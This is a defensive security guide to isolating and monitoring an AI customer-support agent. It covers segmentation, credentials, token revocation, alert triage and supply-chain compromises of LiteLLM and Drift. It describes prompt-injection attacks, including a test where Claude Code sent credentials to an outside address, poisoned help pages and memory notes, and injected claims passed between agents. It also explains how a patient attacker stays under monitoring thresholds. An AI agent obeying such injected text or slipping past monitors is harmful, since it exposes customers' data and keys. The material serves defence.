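A network boundary limits where an attacker can go next and where stolen data can go. The company denies every connection by default and then lists the ones it needs:

| From | Allowed connections |
| --- | --- |
| Support agent | AI gateway, the company's tool servers, helpdesk connector |
| AI gateway | The model developer |
| Index tool server | Document index, embedding model |
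| Database tool server | Customer database |
| Email tool server | The email vendor |
| Helpdesk connector | The helpdesk vendor |
| Customer database | None that it starts itself |

Rules for outgoing traffic are especially important for agents, because an attacker's instructions may have already reached the agent. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving a malicious prompt to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The model's built-in defences are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, but these instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the attack.

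Those limits can also reduce how often people have to approve actions. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. After it added a sandbox that blocked network access by default, requests fell by 84%.

A list of permitted destinations can still be too broad. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that a user's files could be sent from Claude Cowork to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, which the product has to reach. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the session's own token. The support company has the same problem with its email vendor, because permission to contact the vendor's address covers every account there. A proxy, a program that all outgoing requests must pass through, can reject any request that doesn't use the company's own account.

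Vendors of segmentation software make larger claims. At an event covered by MeriTalk, Gary Barlet of Illumio advised agencies to authorise connections to specific data sources and block the rest. In *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents*, Abrams (2026), who works in product marketing at Akamai, recommends tying the rules to a program's cryptographic identity instead of its network address. This is useful when containers are short-lived and their addresses are reused. But Abrams also calls this level of control a "silver bullet" for harmful combinations of permitted tools, and offers no test results. The support agent needs both the database and email, so the rules would allow both connections.

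A blocked connection appears in the log, and an unusual one is worth investigating, but a missing rule leaves no such entry. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes scans by the security firm Lava that found more than 2,000 servers publishing data about their graphics processors (GPUs) to the internet without requiring a login. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations, many of which had probably never looked at their networks from outside. The support company can check for missing rules by regularly scanning its own addresses from an outside machine.

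### Credentials

If the agent's container holds the database password, the agent may be tricked into putting it in an email. The company can instead keep that password in the database tool server, the email key in the email tool server and the model key in the gateway. The agent then needs only its short-lived certificate and the token for the current ticket.

This prevents the agent from leaking the stored keys, but a malicious ticket can still make the agent misuse them through the tool servers, within the limits of the policy.

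A key used from an unfamiliar machine is a sign of theft. To make theft easier to notice, the company can put a decoy key in the agent's container. The decoy opens nothing and no legitimate program uses it, so any attempt to log in with it should raise an alarm.

### Agyn: three boundaries in one design

Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe an open-source platform that combines these three boundaries. It runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. If the support company used it, a ticket would go through these steps:

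1. A message arrives, and the platform starts a separate instance of the agent for that user and conversation.
2. The agent runs in one container and each MCP server in another. They have separate files and processes.
3. The platform puts each secret only in the container that needs it. The container with the email tool gets the email key, and the agent's container gets none of the tools' keys.
4. The agent receives its own certificate and connects to the platform's services over an encrypted network. The service can identify the agent before any application code runs.
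5. Network rules block every service that the agent does not have explicit permission to use.
6. After five minutes without activity, the platform stops the containers and deletes the agent's network identity. It keeps the agent's files and the conversation for next time.

The containers share a loopback interface, the internal address that programs on one machine use to reach each other, so a compromised container could still send requests to a tool server that accepts any local connection. Benkovich and Valkov write that a compromised MCP server has "no view of the agent or other MCPs", which is true of files and processes but does not rule out such requests. The support company should make its tool servers check tokens on local connections too, or run the database tool server elsewhere. It would also have to choose how strong the sandbox is, which Agyn leaves to the operator's settings.

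The Agyn paper, whose authors work for the company behind the platform, reports no attack tests. Its evaluation is a table comparing the features of Agyn and four other platforms, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and Google. Its conclusion that a compromised model "cannot leak credentials or access unauthorised services" is therefore a design goal and not an experimental result. The paper also lists unfinished work, including narrower rules on who may connect to each exposed service, which is a large part of what segmentation is for.

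Anthropic first ran the whole Claude Cowork agent inside a virtual machine, but a failure at start-up made the product unusable. So it moved the agent's main program and local tool servers outside and left only code execution inside. It believes moving the main program reduced security only minimally. The tool servers now run like any other software on the user's computer, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

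### The document index

It is safer for the support company to keep its public help pages and internal refund notes in two indexes with separate credentials than to filter results from a single index, because one programming mistake could remove the filter. The agent's tool server gets credentials only for the public index, so it can't retrieve the refund notes even if somebody misconfigures a search.

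Write access to the index needs its own restriction. A separate program can add documents from an approved repository, while the agent can only read them. If the agent could also write to the index, an attacker could submit a ticket that causes it to save false instructions as a help page, which it would then retrieve when answering other customers.

To test the boundary, the company can put a nonsense phrase in an internal note and search for it every day through the agent's connection. If the phrase appears in the results, the separation has failed. A document in the index with no counterpart in the repository is another warning sign. Neither check shows whether an approved page is accurate, so one could still contain the false refund hotline.

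### Customers and tenants

A tenant is one customer of a service that many customers share. The support company must keep each of its customers' data separate, and it relies on the helpdesk vendor and the cloud provider to keep its own data separate from other firms' data.

For its own customers, the company can have the database enforce the token's one-customer limit on every query. The agent should also start each ticket with an empty conversation. Stored answers are easier to overlook. If the agent saves "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" as the answer to "Where is my parcel?", the next customer who asks may receive the first customer's delivery date.

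The company can create two fictional customers with unusual names and check whether either name ever appears in a reply to anyone else. Ordinary code can also stop an email that contains another customer's order number.

Checking a vendor is harder. The governance design in *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) requires that a compromise of one tenant's workspace not expose another's data. This is a sensible rule to put in a contract, but the company should also ask the vendor for evidence that somebody has tested the separation. With the vendor's permission, the company can open a second account and use it to try to read test data stored in the first.

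### GPU hosts

The company could run its embedding model on a rented GPU in a machine that also runs other firms' containers. Only the boundary between each container and the machine would then keep all the firms' data and models separate.

In 2025, the security firm Wiz found a flaw in this boundary. It was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to a machine's GPUs and which many cloud services depend on. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a malicious container could take full control of its host and then steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on that machine. The flaw had a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The Hacker News (2025) reported Wiz's estimate that it affected 37% of cloud environments. NVIDIA learned of it on 17 May and published a security bulletin on 15 July. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), includes a CISA assessment of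 18 July that lists no known exploitation.

NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, but the same component has had other serious flaws. Wiz disclosed a similar one in 2024. Another, with a severity score of 8.5, became public on 1 July 2026 and affected every version up to 1.19.0, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-24260*. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the version with the fix, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* now list version 1.20.1. Containers can now enforce limits on their GPU memory use, which should help keep one job from taking memory that others need but does not replace isolation.

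Wiz advises companies not to rely on containers alone and to add at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. This is good advice, though virtual machines can fail too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw, with a deliberately partial fix, that lets code inside a microVM read the host's memory. A researcher demonstrated it on the live sandboxes of Vercel, a cloud company, but gained control of a host only in a laboratory copy. Vercel said that no report showed anyone reading customers' files or secrets.

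Flaws can also lie in the software above the virtual machine and the hardware below it. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA fixed 18 flaws in two agent products, NemoClaw and OpenShell, in August. Two, both in OpenShell, scored 9.9, and one let code escape the sandbox. The same month, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) covered an attack in which researchers gained full control of a host by attacking the memory of its workstation GPU.

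The support company may be able to avoid the problem, because its embedding model is small enough that it can probably run on ordinary processors. If it needs a GPU, it can rent a whole machine, run the model in a virtual machine and accept only containers from its internal registry. On a shared host, it would probably not notice an attack that started in another firm's container. It should therefore record the versions of the toolkit and sandbox software in its inventory and ask the provider how quickly it installs fixes.

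### Development and production

Developers need to try new prompts and tools, some of which will behave badly. A boundary between development and production keeps an experiment from reading real customer records or emailing real people. The company can use separate cloud accounts, with different keys and no network connection between them. The development database contains fictional customers, and the development email tool delivers only to a test mailbox.

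The development environment is a good place to test a new tool server. A remote tool can change after the company has approved it, so Anthropic recommends trying tools from outside its reviewed directory on fake data first. Approved code can then move into production, but real customer data shouldn't move into development.

The clearest signs that separation has failed are a test key that works in production and a real customer's name in a test log. The company should look for them by trying forbidden connections from inside the test environment. In 2026, several AI developers found that test environments they had thought were isolated were not. The Stack names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among those with sandbox failures. Vercel points out that an agent doesn't need to break out of its virtual machine if the company has overlooked a single network path.

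### Instructions inside permitted text

These boundaries control which programs can connect, which files they can open and which keys they can use. But the support agent's job is to move text across them. A firewall can check that a message comes from the index tool server over a listed connection, but not whether a sentence in it will change what the model does next.

A poisoned document can carry instructions to the model by the same route as the false refund hotline. An attacker posts a paragraph in a customer forum, the company copies it into its help pages, and the index tool server later returns it to the model. Every connection is on the list, so the list does not stop the attack. Checking the tool server's code would not help either, because, as Anthropic puts it, "An audited connector isn't the same as audited data."

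Shared memory can carry instructions from one task to a later one. Suppose the agent keeps notes to help with future tickets, and an attacker uses a ticket to get it to write that customers with a certain email domain have already proved their identity. When the ticket closes, the company deletes the container, which removes any malicious program in it but not the notes. The next day, the agent starts in a new container, loads the notes and treats the false statement as company knowledge. Agyn's saved files and conversations could preserve such a statement in the same way, though only within one conversation if the platform works as described.

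Instructions can also pass from one agent to another. Suppose a refund agent runs in a separate segment, never reads tickets and accepts requests only from the support agent. An attacker writes a ticket that leads the support agent to report, "Identity confirmed, full refund approved." The refund agent has good evidence that the support agent sent the message, but no evidence that the message is true. If it trusts the support agent more than it would trust a ticket, it will give the attacker's claim more credibility than if it had read the ticket itself. Anthropic warns of this risk when a main agent trusts a sub-agent's output more than raw results from a tool.

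The company can reduce the danger by passing less free text between agents. The support agent could send the refund agent only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary code would then check the customer's identity and the size of the refund against the company's records. The company can also keep separate memory notes for each customer, delete them after a set time and let the model fill in only a few defined fields. If the company uses labels like those in FIDES, they have to stay attached to the text when it is saved to memory or passed to other agents.

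Some free text has to cross the boundary, because customer messages and help pages don't come in fixed fields. Anthropic uses a smaller model to inspect the results of tool calls before the main model reads them, and trains its models to resist injected instructions. In a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. The 100-attempt figure is more relevant to a support desk, where an attacker can keep sending tickets.

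A successful attack of this kind is hard to find afterwards because the log contains only an authorised call. The company can make such attacks easier to trace by recording which documents, notes and messages the model read before each action. If an employee later finds the false paragraph from the forum, the company can look up every reply the model wrote after reading it and contact the customers who received one.

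## Re-checking access during a task and withdrawing it

To limit an attack in progress, the company has to keep checking the agent while it works and be able to withdraw its access quickly. Tracing a false paragraph through the log helps only after the emails have gone out. "Continuous verification" can mean three different kinds of checking, so a company that has one may wrongly believe it has all three.

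### Identity, conditions and behaviour

Re-authenticating a program means making it prove its identity again. For example, when the support agent's certificate comes up for renewal, the issuing system rechecks the agent's system account and image hash. A thief who tries to renew the certificate from another machine fails this check, but the genuine agent passes it regardless of the instructions it is following.

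Re-checking the conditions of access means repeating the original decision with current information. Maria may have left the company since she opened the ticket, the ticket may have closed, or someone may have reported a serious flaw in the agent's software.

Judging behaviour means comparing what the agent does with what its task should require. The company can check the sequence of tool calls, the records read, the recipients and the amount of data against fixed limits or the agent's past behaviour. It can also use another language model to assess the behaviour, though any text that misled the agent may also mislead that model.

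The malicious ticket from the first section, which asks for a stranger's address, gets these results:

| Check | Evidence | Result for the malicious ticket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Certificate, private key, image hash | Passes: this is the genuine agent |
| Conditions | Employee's status, ticket status, known flaws, threat reports | Passes: nothing has changed |
| Behaviour, against past tickets | Usual number of records and emails | Passes: the numbers are close to normal |
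| Behaviour, against a limit for this ticket | Whose record the agent requested | Fails: the record isn't the sender's |

Only the last check catches the attack, because it relies on a written record of what the ticket should need. Comparison with past behaviour is better at catching bulk theft, but a patient attacker can stay below its threshold. If the agent handles 500 tickets a day and the attacker takes one extra record on every tenth ticket, the average rises from 1.0 records per ticket to 1.1, and the attacker collects about 18,000 records in a year.

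None of the three catches the false refund hotline, because the agent does exactly what its task requires.

### Withdrawing access in order

Suppose an attacker gets malicious code into the agent's program and starts copying customer records. The company's response has six steps:

1. Detect: the database tool server's log shows lookups that match no open ticket.
2. Decide: a rule or an employee chooses how much to withdraw. It could be one token, the agent's whole identity, or the identity of every agent that runs the same image.
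3. Signal: the decision goes to every service that accepts the agent's credentials, including the gateway, the tool servers and the helpdesk vendor.
4. Invalidate tokens: the authorisation server refuses to issue new tokens, and the services reject the old ones.
5. Stop running jobs: the company shuts down the agent's container, closes its open connections and deletes any unsent emails.
6. Rotate stored secrets: engineers replace every key and password that the attacker could have read.

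Invalidating a token may not stop its use immediately. Many tokens are self-contained, so a tool server checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorisation server, and will keep accepting a withdrawn token until it expires. The company can make the tool server check every token with the authorisation server, but this slows each request and stops all work if the authorisation server goes down. Or it can send the tool servers a list of withdrawn tokens. The list has to include any tokens the agent obtained in exchange for a withdrawn one, because cancelling the original doesn't necessarily cancel those. Certificates have a similar delay, because deleting the agent's registration prevents the next renewal but leaves the current certificate valid until it expires.

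Running jobs need to be stopped separately because a database often checks credentials only when a connection opens. A large query that started before the company cancelled the token can keep returning records afterwards.

Engineers replace secrets last. If they change a password while the attacker's code is still running in the program that uses it, the attacker can read the new password too.

### How much a thief can copy

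Suppose the company never narrowed the agent's permissions, and a thief steals a token that can read all 200,000 customer records. At an illustrative rate of 100 records a second, the thief could copy them all in about 33 minutes.

| Token lifetime | Records copied before the token expires |
| --- | --- |
| 60 minutes | All 200,000 |
| 15 minutes | 90,000 |
| 5 minutes | 30,000 |
| 1 minute | 6,000 |

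These are worst cases, in which the thief gets the token just after the authorisation server issues it. They also assume that the thief can't renew it, which is realistic for someone who found the token in a log. But an attacker running code inside the agent can use the agent's own key to request a new token every five minutes.

That attacker can copy records until the company detects the attack and the last token then expires, so the maximum loss is the copying speed multiplied by that total time. With 20 minutes to detection and a five-minute token, the attacker can copy up to 150,000 records. If the services could reject the token as soon as the company detected the attack, the maximum would fall to 120,000. If the company kept the five-minute token but detected the attack in two minutes, it would fall to 42,000. Short tokens are therefore useful, but they can't make up for slow detection.

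Tighter permissions help more than either. An agent that answers 500 tickets a day doesn't need to read 100 records a second. If the tool server limits the agent to ten records a minute, a thief with a stolen five-minute token can read at most 50 records, or only one if the token covers just ticket 4812.

A token with a one-minute lifetime must be renewed 60 times an hour, and any outage of the authorisation server longer than a minute stops every agent. Microsoft sets a default lifetime of one hour. The blogger lydiagraslie writes in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that Microsoft first tried shorter lifetimes, which hurt performance and reliability without really removing the risk.

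### Signals that end a session early

Microsoft then turned to continuous access evaluation, which cancels a token in response to certain events instead of waiting for it to expire. *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026), from Office 365 for IT Pros, explains that some Microsoft services monitor events such as a password reset or a deleted account and can end access in near real time.

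Because events now end the session, Microsoft lets these tokens last much longer, up to 28 hours according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. This is reasonable if the signal arrives, but if nobody notices the theft, a thief has time to copy the example database 50 times.

Coverage for programs is narrower than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to its own cloud data. It also excludes managed identities, the accounts that Microsoft's cloud manages on a program's behalf. The feature would not protect the support agent's customer database.

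A company should also measure how quickly its own services cut off access. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes how Fabian Bader timed revocation on Microsoft Graph in 15 scenarios. Some ordinary tokens also stopped working early, for instance after an administrator disabled the account. Some changes to a user's login methods did not count as events. Bader ran the tests only once, so his timings are a rough guide.

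Microsoft can send signals between its own services, but the support agent also uses a helpdesk vendor and an email vendor. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three standards for sending signals between companies. The Shared Signals Framework delivers the messages. RISC (Risk Information Sharing and Coordination) covers changes to accounts, and CAEP (the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile) covers changes during a session.

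*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight CAEP messages and includes "robotic users" in its scope. The most useful for an agent are "session revoked", "credential change", "token claims change" and "risk level change", which rates a subject as low, medium or high risk. The other four report when a login method becomes stronger or weaker, whether a device complies with policy, when a new session starts, and when an existing one is seen.

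If the company withdraws the support agent's access, its identity provider can send the helpdesk vendor a signed "session revoked" message that identifies the session and gives the time and a reason. The vendor then decides how to respond. The provider can push the message immediately, or the vendor can poll for new messages at intervals. In the example above, polling once a minute could expose another 6,000 records.

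CAEP has no message for reporting that an agent has followed injected instructions. The company could report the agent as high-risk, but only after a person or a tool had noticed what had happened.

Two products can also both support CAEP and still have trouble working together. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets out a minimum that products should share, but it requires only one of three uses: ending sessions, reporting credential changes or reporting device compliance. A vendor could meet that minimum by reporting device compliance alone, which would not help the support agent. The profile is still a draft. In September the working group decided to revise it and restart the reviews, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

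Adoption seems to be growing. In *Why CAEP matters now*, Tulshibagwale (2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters, though he was then chief technology officer of a company that sells products based on the standard. The support company should ask each vendor which messages it accepts, whether it acts on them for programs as well as people, and how fast.

### A thousand false alarms a day

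Fast signals are useful only if the company can tell which agents to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that a larger company's agents take one million actions a day, ten of them malicious, and that its monitoring flags 99% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions per day | 10 | 999,990 |
| Alerts per day | 9.9 | About 1,000 |

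Only about one alert in a hundred is real. At five minutes each, checking them all takes 84 hours of work a day. A better detection rate would barely help, because even perfect detection would add only a tenth of an alert. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%.

The support company's agent makes only about 2,000 calls a day, so the same monitoring would produce two false alarms a day, few enough for an employee to investigate properly.

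At the larger company, investigators can group alerts by session. If the ten malicious actions belong to one attack, they will probably appear as a cluster from one agent, while most false alarms will be scattered. This method stops working when false alarms cluster too, for example after a prompt change makes hundreds of agents behave slightly differently.

During bulk theft, waiting for an investigator gives the attacker time to take more records. In the earlier example, a 15-minute wait loses 90,000. But if the larger company automatically suspended an agent at every alert, it would suspend one about every 86 seconds, nearly always wrongly. An attacker who worked out what triggers an alert could also shut down the support desk by sending in tickets that trigger one.

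The response to suspicious behaviour should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do. If the agent requests a second customer's record on a one-customer ticket, the tool server can refuse automatically, and the worst outcome is that a person has to handle a legitimate ticket. If the agent's behaviour merely looks unusual, the company can slow the agent down and hold its emails for review. Several alerts from one session within a few minutes would justify cancelling the session's tokens immediately and investigating afterwards.

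Few companies appear able to do this. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) surveyed 1,253 security and IT professionals and asked whether their organisations could stop an agent's risky action, such as deleting a code repository, before it happened. Only 9% said they could. Another 24% could stop some actions, 35% would see the action only in the logs afterwards, and 32% could not see what agents did.

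Netskope, which sells such controls, supported the survey, and the report's headline makes the situation look worse than the answers do. The headline's 91% who can't reliably stop an agent include the 24% who can stop some actions. The figures also seem to cover all respondents, although 10% said their organisations prohibit agents and 34% had them only in experiments, so some of those with no visibility may have had little agent activity to monitor. Even so, a firm that learns of an action only from its logs can't use any of the automatic responses above.

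### Monitoring agents on a research cluster

Li and colleagues built AEGIS, a system for high-performance computing clusters that combines behavioural limits with automatic responses. Their method, behavioural attestation, produces signed evidence of what an agent has done and checks it against what the agent's task allows.

Each agent starts with a profile that limits its files, network destinations, tools, running time and data exchange with other agents. The system ties the profile to the agent's job number so an attacker can't substitute a looser one. A monitor in the machine's operating system records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts, its connections and the amount of data it moves. The monitor sends a signed bundle of this evidence to a central verifier every second.

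The verifier also compares agents with each other. If one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, it can raise an alert for a possible hidden channel. The response depends on how serious the violation is:

| Violation | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Minor | Slow the agent down |
| Moderate | Remove its access to shared files |
| Severe | Suspend the job |
| Critical | End the job and revoke its credentials |

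Li and colleagues ran four attacks three times each: instructions hidden in shared files, instructions left by another user's job on the same machine, a compromised tool, and two agents cooperating to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected every attack in about half a second. That figure mostly reflects the test's design, since the attacks began midway through a one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval, detection took five seconds. An attacker copying 100 records a second would get about 50 in half a second, plus any that leaked before the response took effect.

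On the same attacks, data-loss prevention, file auditing and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four. Software that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none, which fits the weakness of comparing an agent only with its own past. However, the researchers wrote both the attacks and the limits, and they ran the comparison in a controlled simulation. AEGIS caught only three of the four with its default settings, which turn off an optional list of known injection patterns.

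AEGIS raised no false alarms, but the test included only 42 legitimate actions. If those actions were a fair sample, a system with a 7% false alarm rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising none. At one million legitimate actions a day, that rate would mean 70,000 false alarms. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 legitimate actions without a false alarm.

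The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's capacity at the default interval. Monitoring slowed file reads by 28% in a stress test, though Li and colleagues regard this as an upper bound. They also acknowledge that AEGIS reacts after the first harmful step, depends on an uncompromised operating system, and misses anything that a badly written profile allows.

This last limit would matter most for the support agent. AEGIS would log a permitted connection to the database tool server, but not which customer's record the agent requested, because the message is encrypted. The malicious ticket would therefore produce no violation. For this kind of agent, monitoring has to happen in the tool server, where the customer number is visible.

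### Letting language models decide

AEGIS enforces limits set before the agent starts. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a prototype in which language models make the access decisions.

An enforcement point sends each request to a coordinating agent, which consults up to eight specialists. Three of them, for identity, certificates and threats, can refuse a request outright. If none does, up to five others look at matters such as device health, data policy and logs. Each specialist retrieves the most relevant written policies, then returns a trust score and its confidence in that score, both from 0 to 1. Ordinary code combines them:

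```
trust = sum of (confidence × score) / sum of confidence
```

Suppose two specialists each give a score of 0.9 with a confidence of 0.9, and a third finds something odd in the logs and gives 0.3 with a confidence of 0.3 (these figures are invented). The combined score is about 0.81. The system would allow the request in an area with a threshold of 0.70 and refuse it in a more sensitive one with a threshold of 0.85. The third specialist's warning has little effect on the score because its confidence is low.

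The prototype repeats the decision every ten minutes during a session and can revoke access if the score drops. A thief copying 100 records a second could take 60,000 between two checks.

Roy and colleagues tested it on 160 synthetic requests in a simulated military network, half of which it was supposed to allow. They also tested the same policies, written as fixed rules, on the same requests.

| | Language models | Fixed rules |
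| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 100% |
| Wrongly allowed | 3 of 80 | 0 |
| Wrongly refused | 5 of 80 | 0 |
| Time per decision | 46 to 134 seconds | 0.7 milliseconds |

The error counts come from the paper's text and match its percentages, although two figures in its table of outcomes appear to be swapped. The prototype handled at most 0.61 requests a minute. At that speed, it would need more than two days to decide the 2,000 calls that the support agent makes in one day, and at the same error rate it would wrongly refuse about 125 of them. Much of the delay probably comes from running the model without a graphics processor, so better hardware would make the prototype faster but not necessarily more accurate.

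The test favours fixed rules in one respect, because the forbidden requests had clear faults, such as a failed login check or outdated software, that are easy to write rules about. Roy and colleagues argue that models would handle new kinds of attack better, explain their decisions to staff, and adapt faster because an administrator can change a written policy without changing any code. The prototype did change a decision after a policy update, but a rule engine can also load new rules, and the prototype wasn't tested on new kinds of attack. In one scenario, the policies the models used were also precise conditions that somebody had to write.

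Roy and colleagues did not test prompt injection either and list it as an open question. Request details and retrieved policies go straight into the models' prompts. If the support agent's requests included a reason taken from a ticket, the customer's text would reach the models that decide whether to trust the request. The specialists have separate roles but all run on one shared model, so they are less independent than they appear.

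On this evidence, the company should use fixed rules to decide access wherever it can state the conditions, which includes nearly everything in the policy for ticket 4812. A language model can still summarise alerts, flag unusual sessions for a closer look, or suggest new rules for an engineer to review. If it can only add restrictions, an attacker who manipulates it may cause delays or hide a warning, but can't use it to open a record that the rules protect.

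## Compromised packages and vendors that many firms trust

The support company's access rules run on software and services from other organisations, and attackers can get into those too. Two recent attacks went through LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway like the one the support agent uses. A third went through Drift, a chat agent that many firms put on their websites.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

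Trivy is a free vulnerability scanner that Aqua Security maintains. Many software projects run it in their build pipeline, the automated jobs that test, package and publish each new version. The pipeline often also holds the keys needed to publish.

According to Aqua Security (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated jobs in late February and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. On 19 March the attackers published a malicious Trivy version, 0.69.4. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), they also moved 76 of the 77 version labels on an add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub. A project that had chosen an older, harmless version by its label now got the attackers' code.

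LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest version of the Trivy scanner on every run, without a pinned version or checksum, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name two more causes. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM. The scanner could therefore read publishing keys it didn't need.

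On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. They apparently bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and left its source code on GitHub untouched. The two versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys from the machines they ran on, and sent this data to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

| Who trusted what | What the trust rested on | What the attackers gained |
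| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivy's release process trusted a privileged token | Possession of the token | The ability to publish as Trivy |
| LiteLLM's pipeline trusted the newest Trivy | The name "Trivy" in a software repository | LiteLLM's publishing keys |
| PyPI trusted LiteLLM's publishing key | Possession of the key | Two malicious versions under LiteLLM's name |
| Users trusted the newest LiteLLM | The name "litellm" on PyPI | The users' own credentials |

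Some of those users never chose to install LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that agent frameworks and MCP servers could have pulled it in as a dependency. The support company's database tool server might have done this, even though the company thinks of LiteLLM only as its gateway.

### Exposure and confirmed theft

Sources disagree on how long the compromised March versions of LiteLLM were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) says two hours or more. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) counts anyone who installed LiteLLM without a pin between 10:39 and about 16:00 UTC as affected, a period of more than five hours. A company that did so 90 minutes after the upload would be safe by LiteLLM's estimate but exposed by the other two. It should assume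 it was affected, and LiteLLM's own advice to users covers the same period as Integrity360's.

The number of victims is harder to estimate. Sonatype reports three million downloads a day across all versions. At a steady rate, that is about 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 670,000 between 10:39 and 16:00, but many of those would have been of an older version. A download also doesn't mean that the code ran or found anything valuable.

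In August, two security firms provided better evidence of how many organisations the March attack had exposed. Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco. CloudSEK estimated that close to 2,500 organisations were exposed. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports both figures.

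Unlike a download count, the archive shows that the attackers took data. It doesn't show that 2,488 companies lost a working key, because a company's domain might appear in a file through an employee's email address or a supplier that ran the malicious version. Some of the keys had probably expired or never worked. The archive therefore suggests that roughly 2,500 organisations were exposed and that an unknown share of them lost something an attacker could use.

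### LiteLLM again, October 2026

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March by moving publishing to short-lived credentials, signing its container images, and requiring approval from an account tied to one laptop in its office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Its pipeline still built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October.

LiteLLM at first suspected a software vulnerability and tokens left in log files. Two days later its director of security and one of its engineers, Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, replaced that account with a different one:

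1. On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running agents. The team noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation. It never revoked the master key.
2. The platform was an experiment in letting agents propose code changes on GitHub. It held a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's whole organisation, with no limits on what the token could do.
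3. On 10 October an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token. With it, the attacker obtained the tokens of two engineers as well.
4. The attacker tried to change the release process through the normal approval procedure and failed, because few people could approve such a change. The owner's token could switch that restriction off, so the attacker did that instead.
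5. Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the office-laptop rule so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The master key had been publicly exposed 136 days before the attacker used it, and anyone could have kept a copy. The agent platform only needed permission to propose changes, but LiteLLM had given it permission to do anything. The policy for ticket 4812 removes this kind of excess privilege, but here the privilege belonged to a supplier, and its customers could not see it.

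The two-engineer rule failed because GitHub checked for two accounts, and one attacker had both. GitHub normally asks an owner to log in again before a sensitive change, but Jensen and Wang explain that tokens of this kind skip that step. The owner's identity was therefore checked carefully at login but hardly at all before sensitive changes. The old laptop rule would have been harder to get past, although Jensen and Wang concede that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed that rule too.

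The malicious package went online at about 11:40 UTC, and LiteLLM noticed it shortly before 13:00. PyPI stopped serving it at 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20, because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who could remove them.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security firm Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Build machines often download the same package many times, so the number of affected firms is presumably much smaller. There is direct evidence that the attacker used some of what the malware stole, because within about four and a half hours someone was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

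### Drift's stolen tokens, August 2025

Drift, a chatbot owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on a firm's website and refers promising ones to the firm's sales staff. To do this, it needs access to the firm's account at Salesforce, a hosted service for customer records, so Drift stored an OAuth token for each of its customers.

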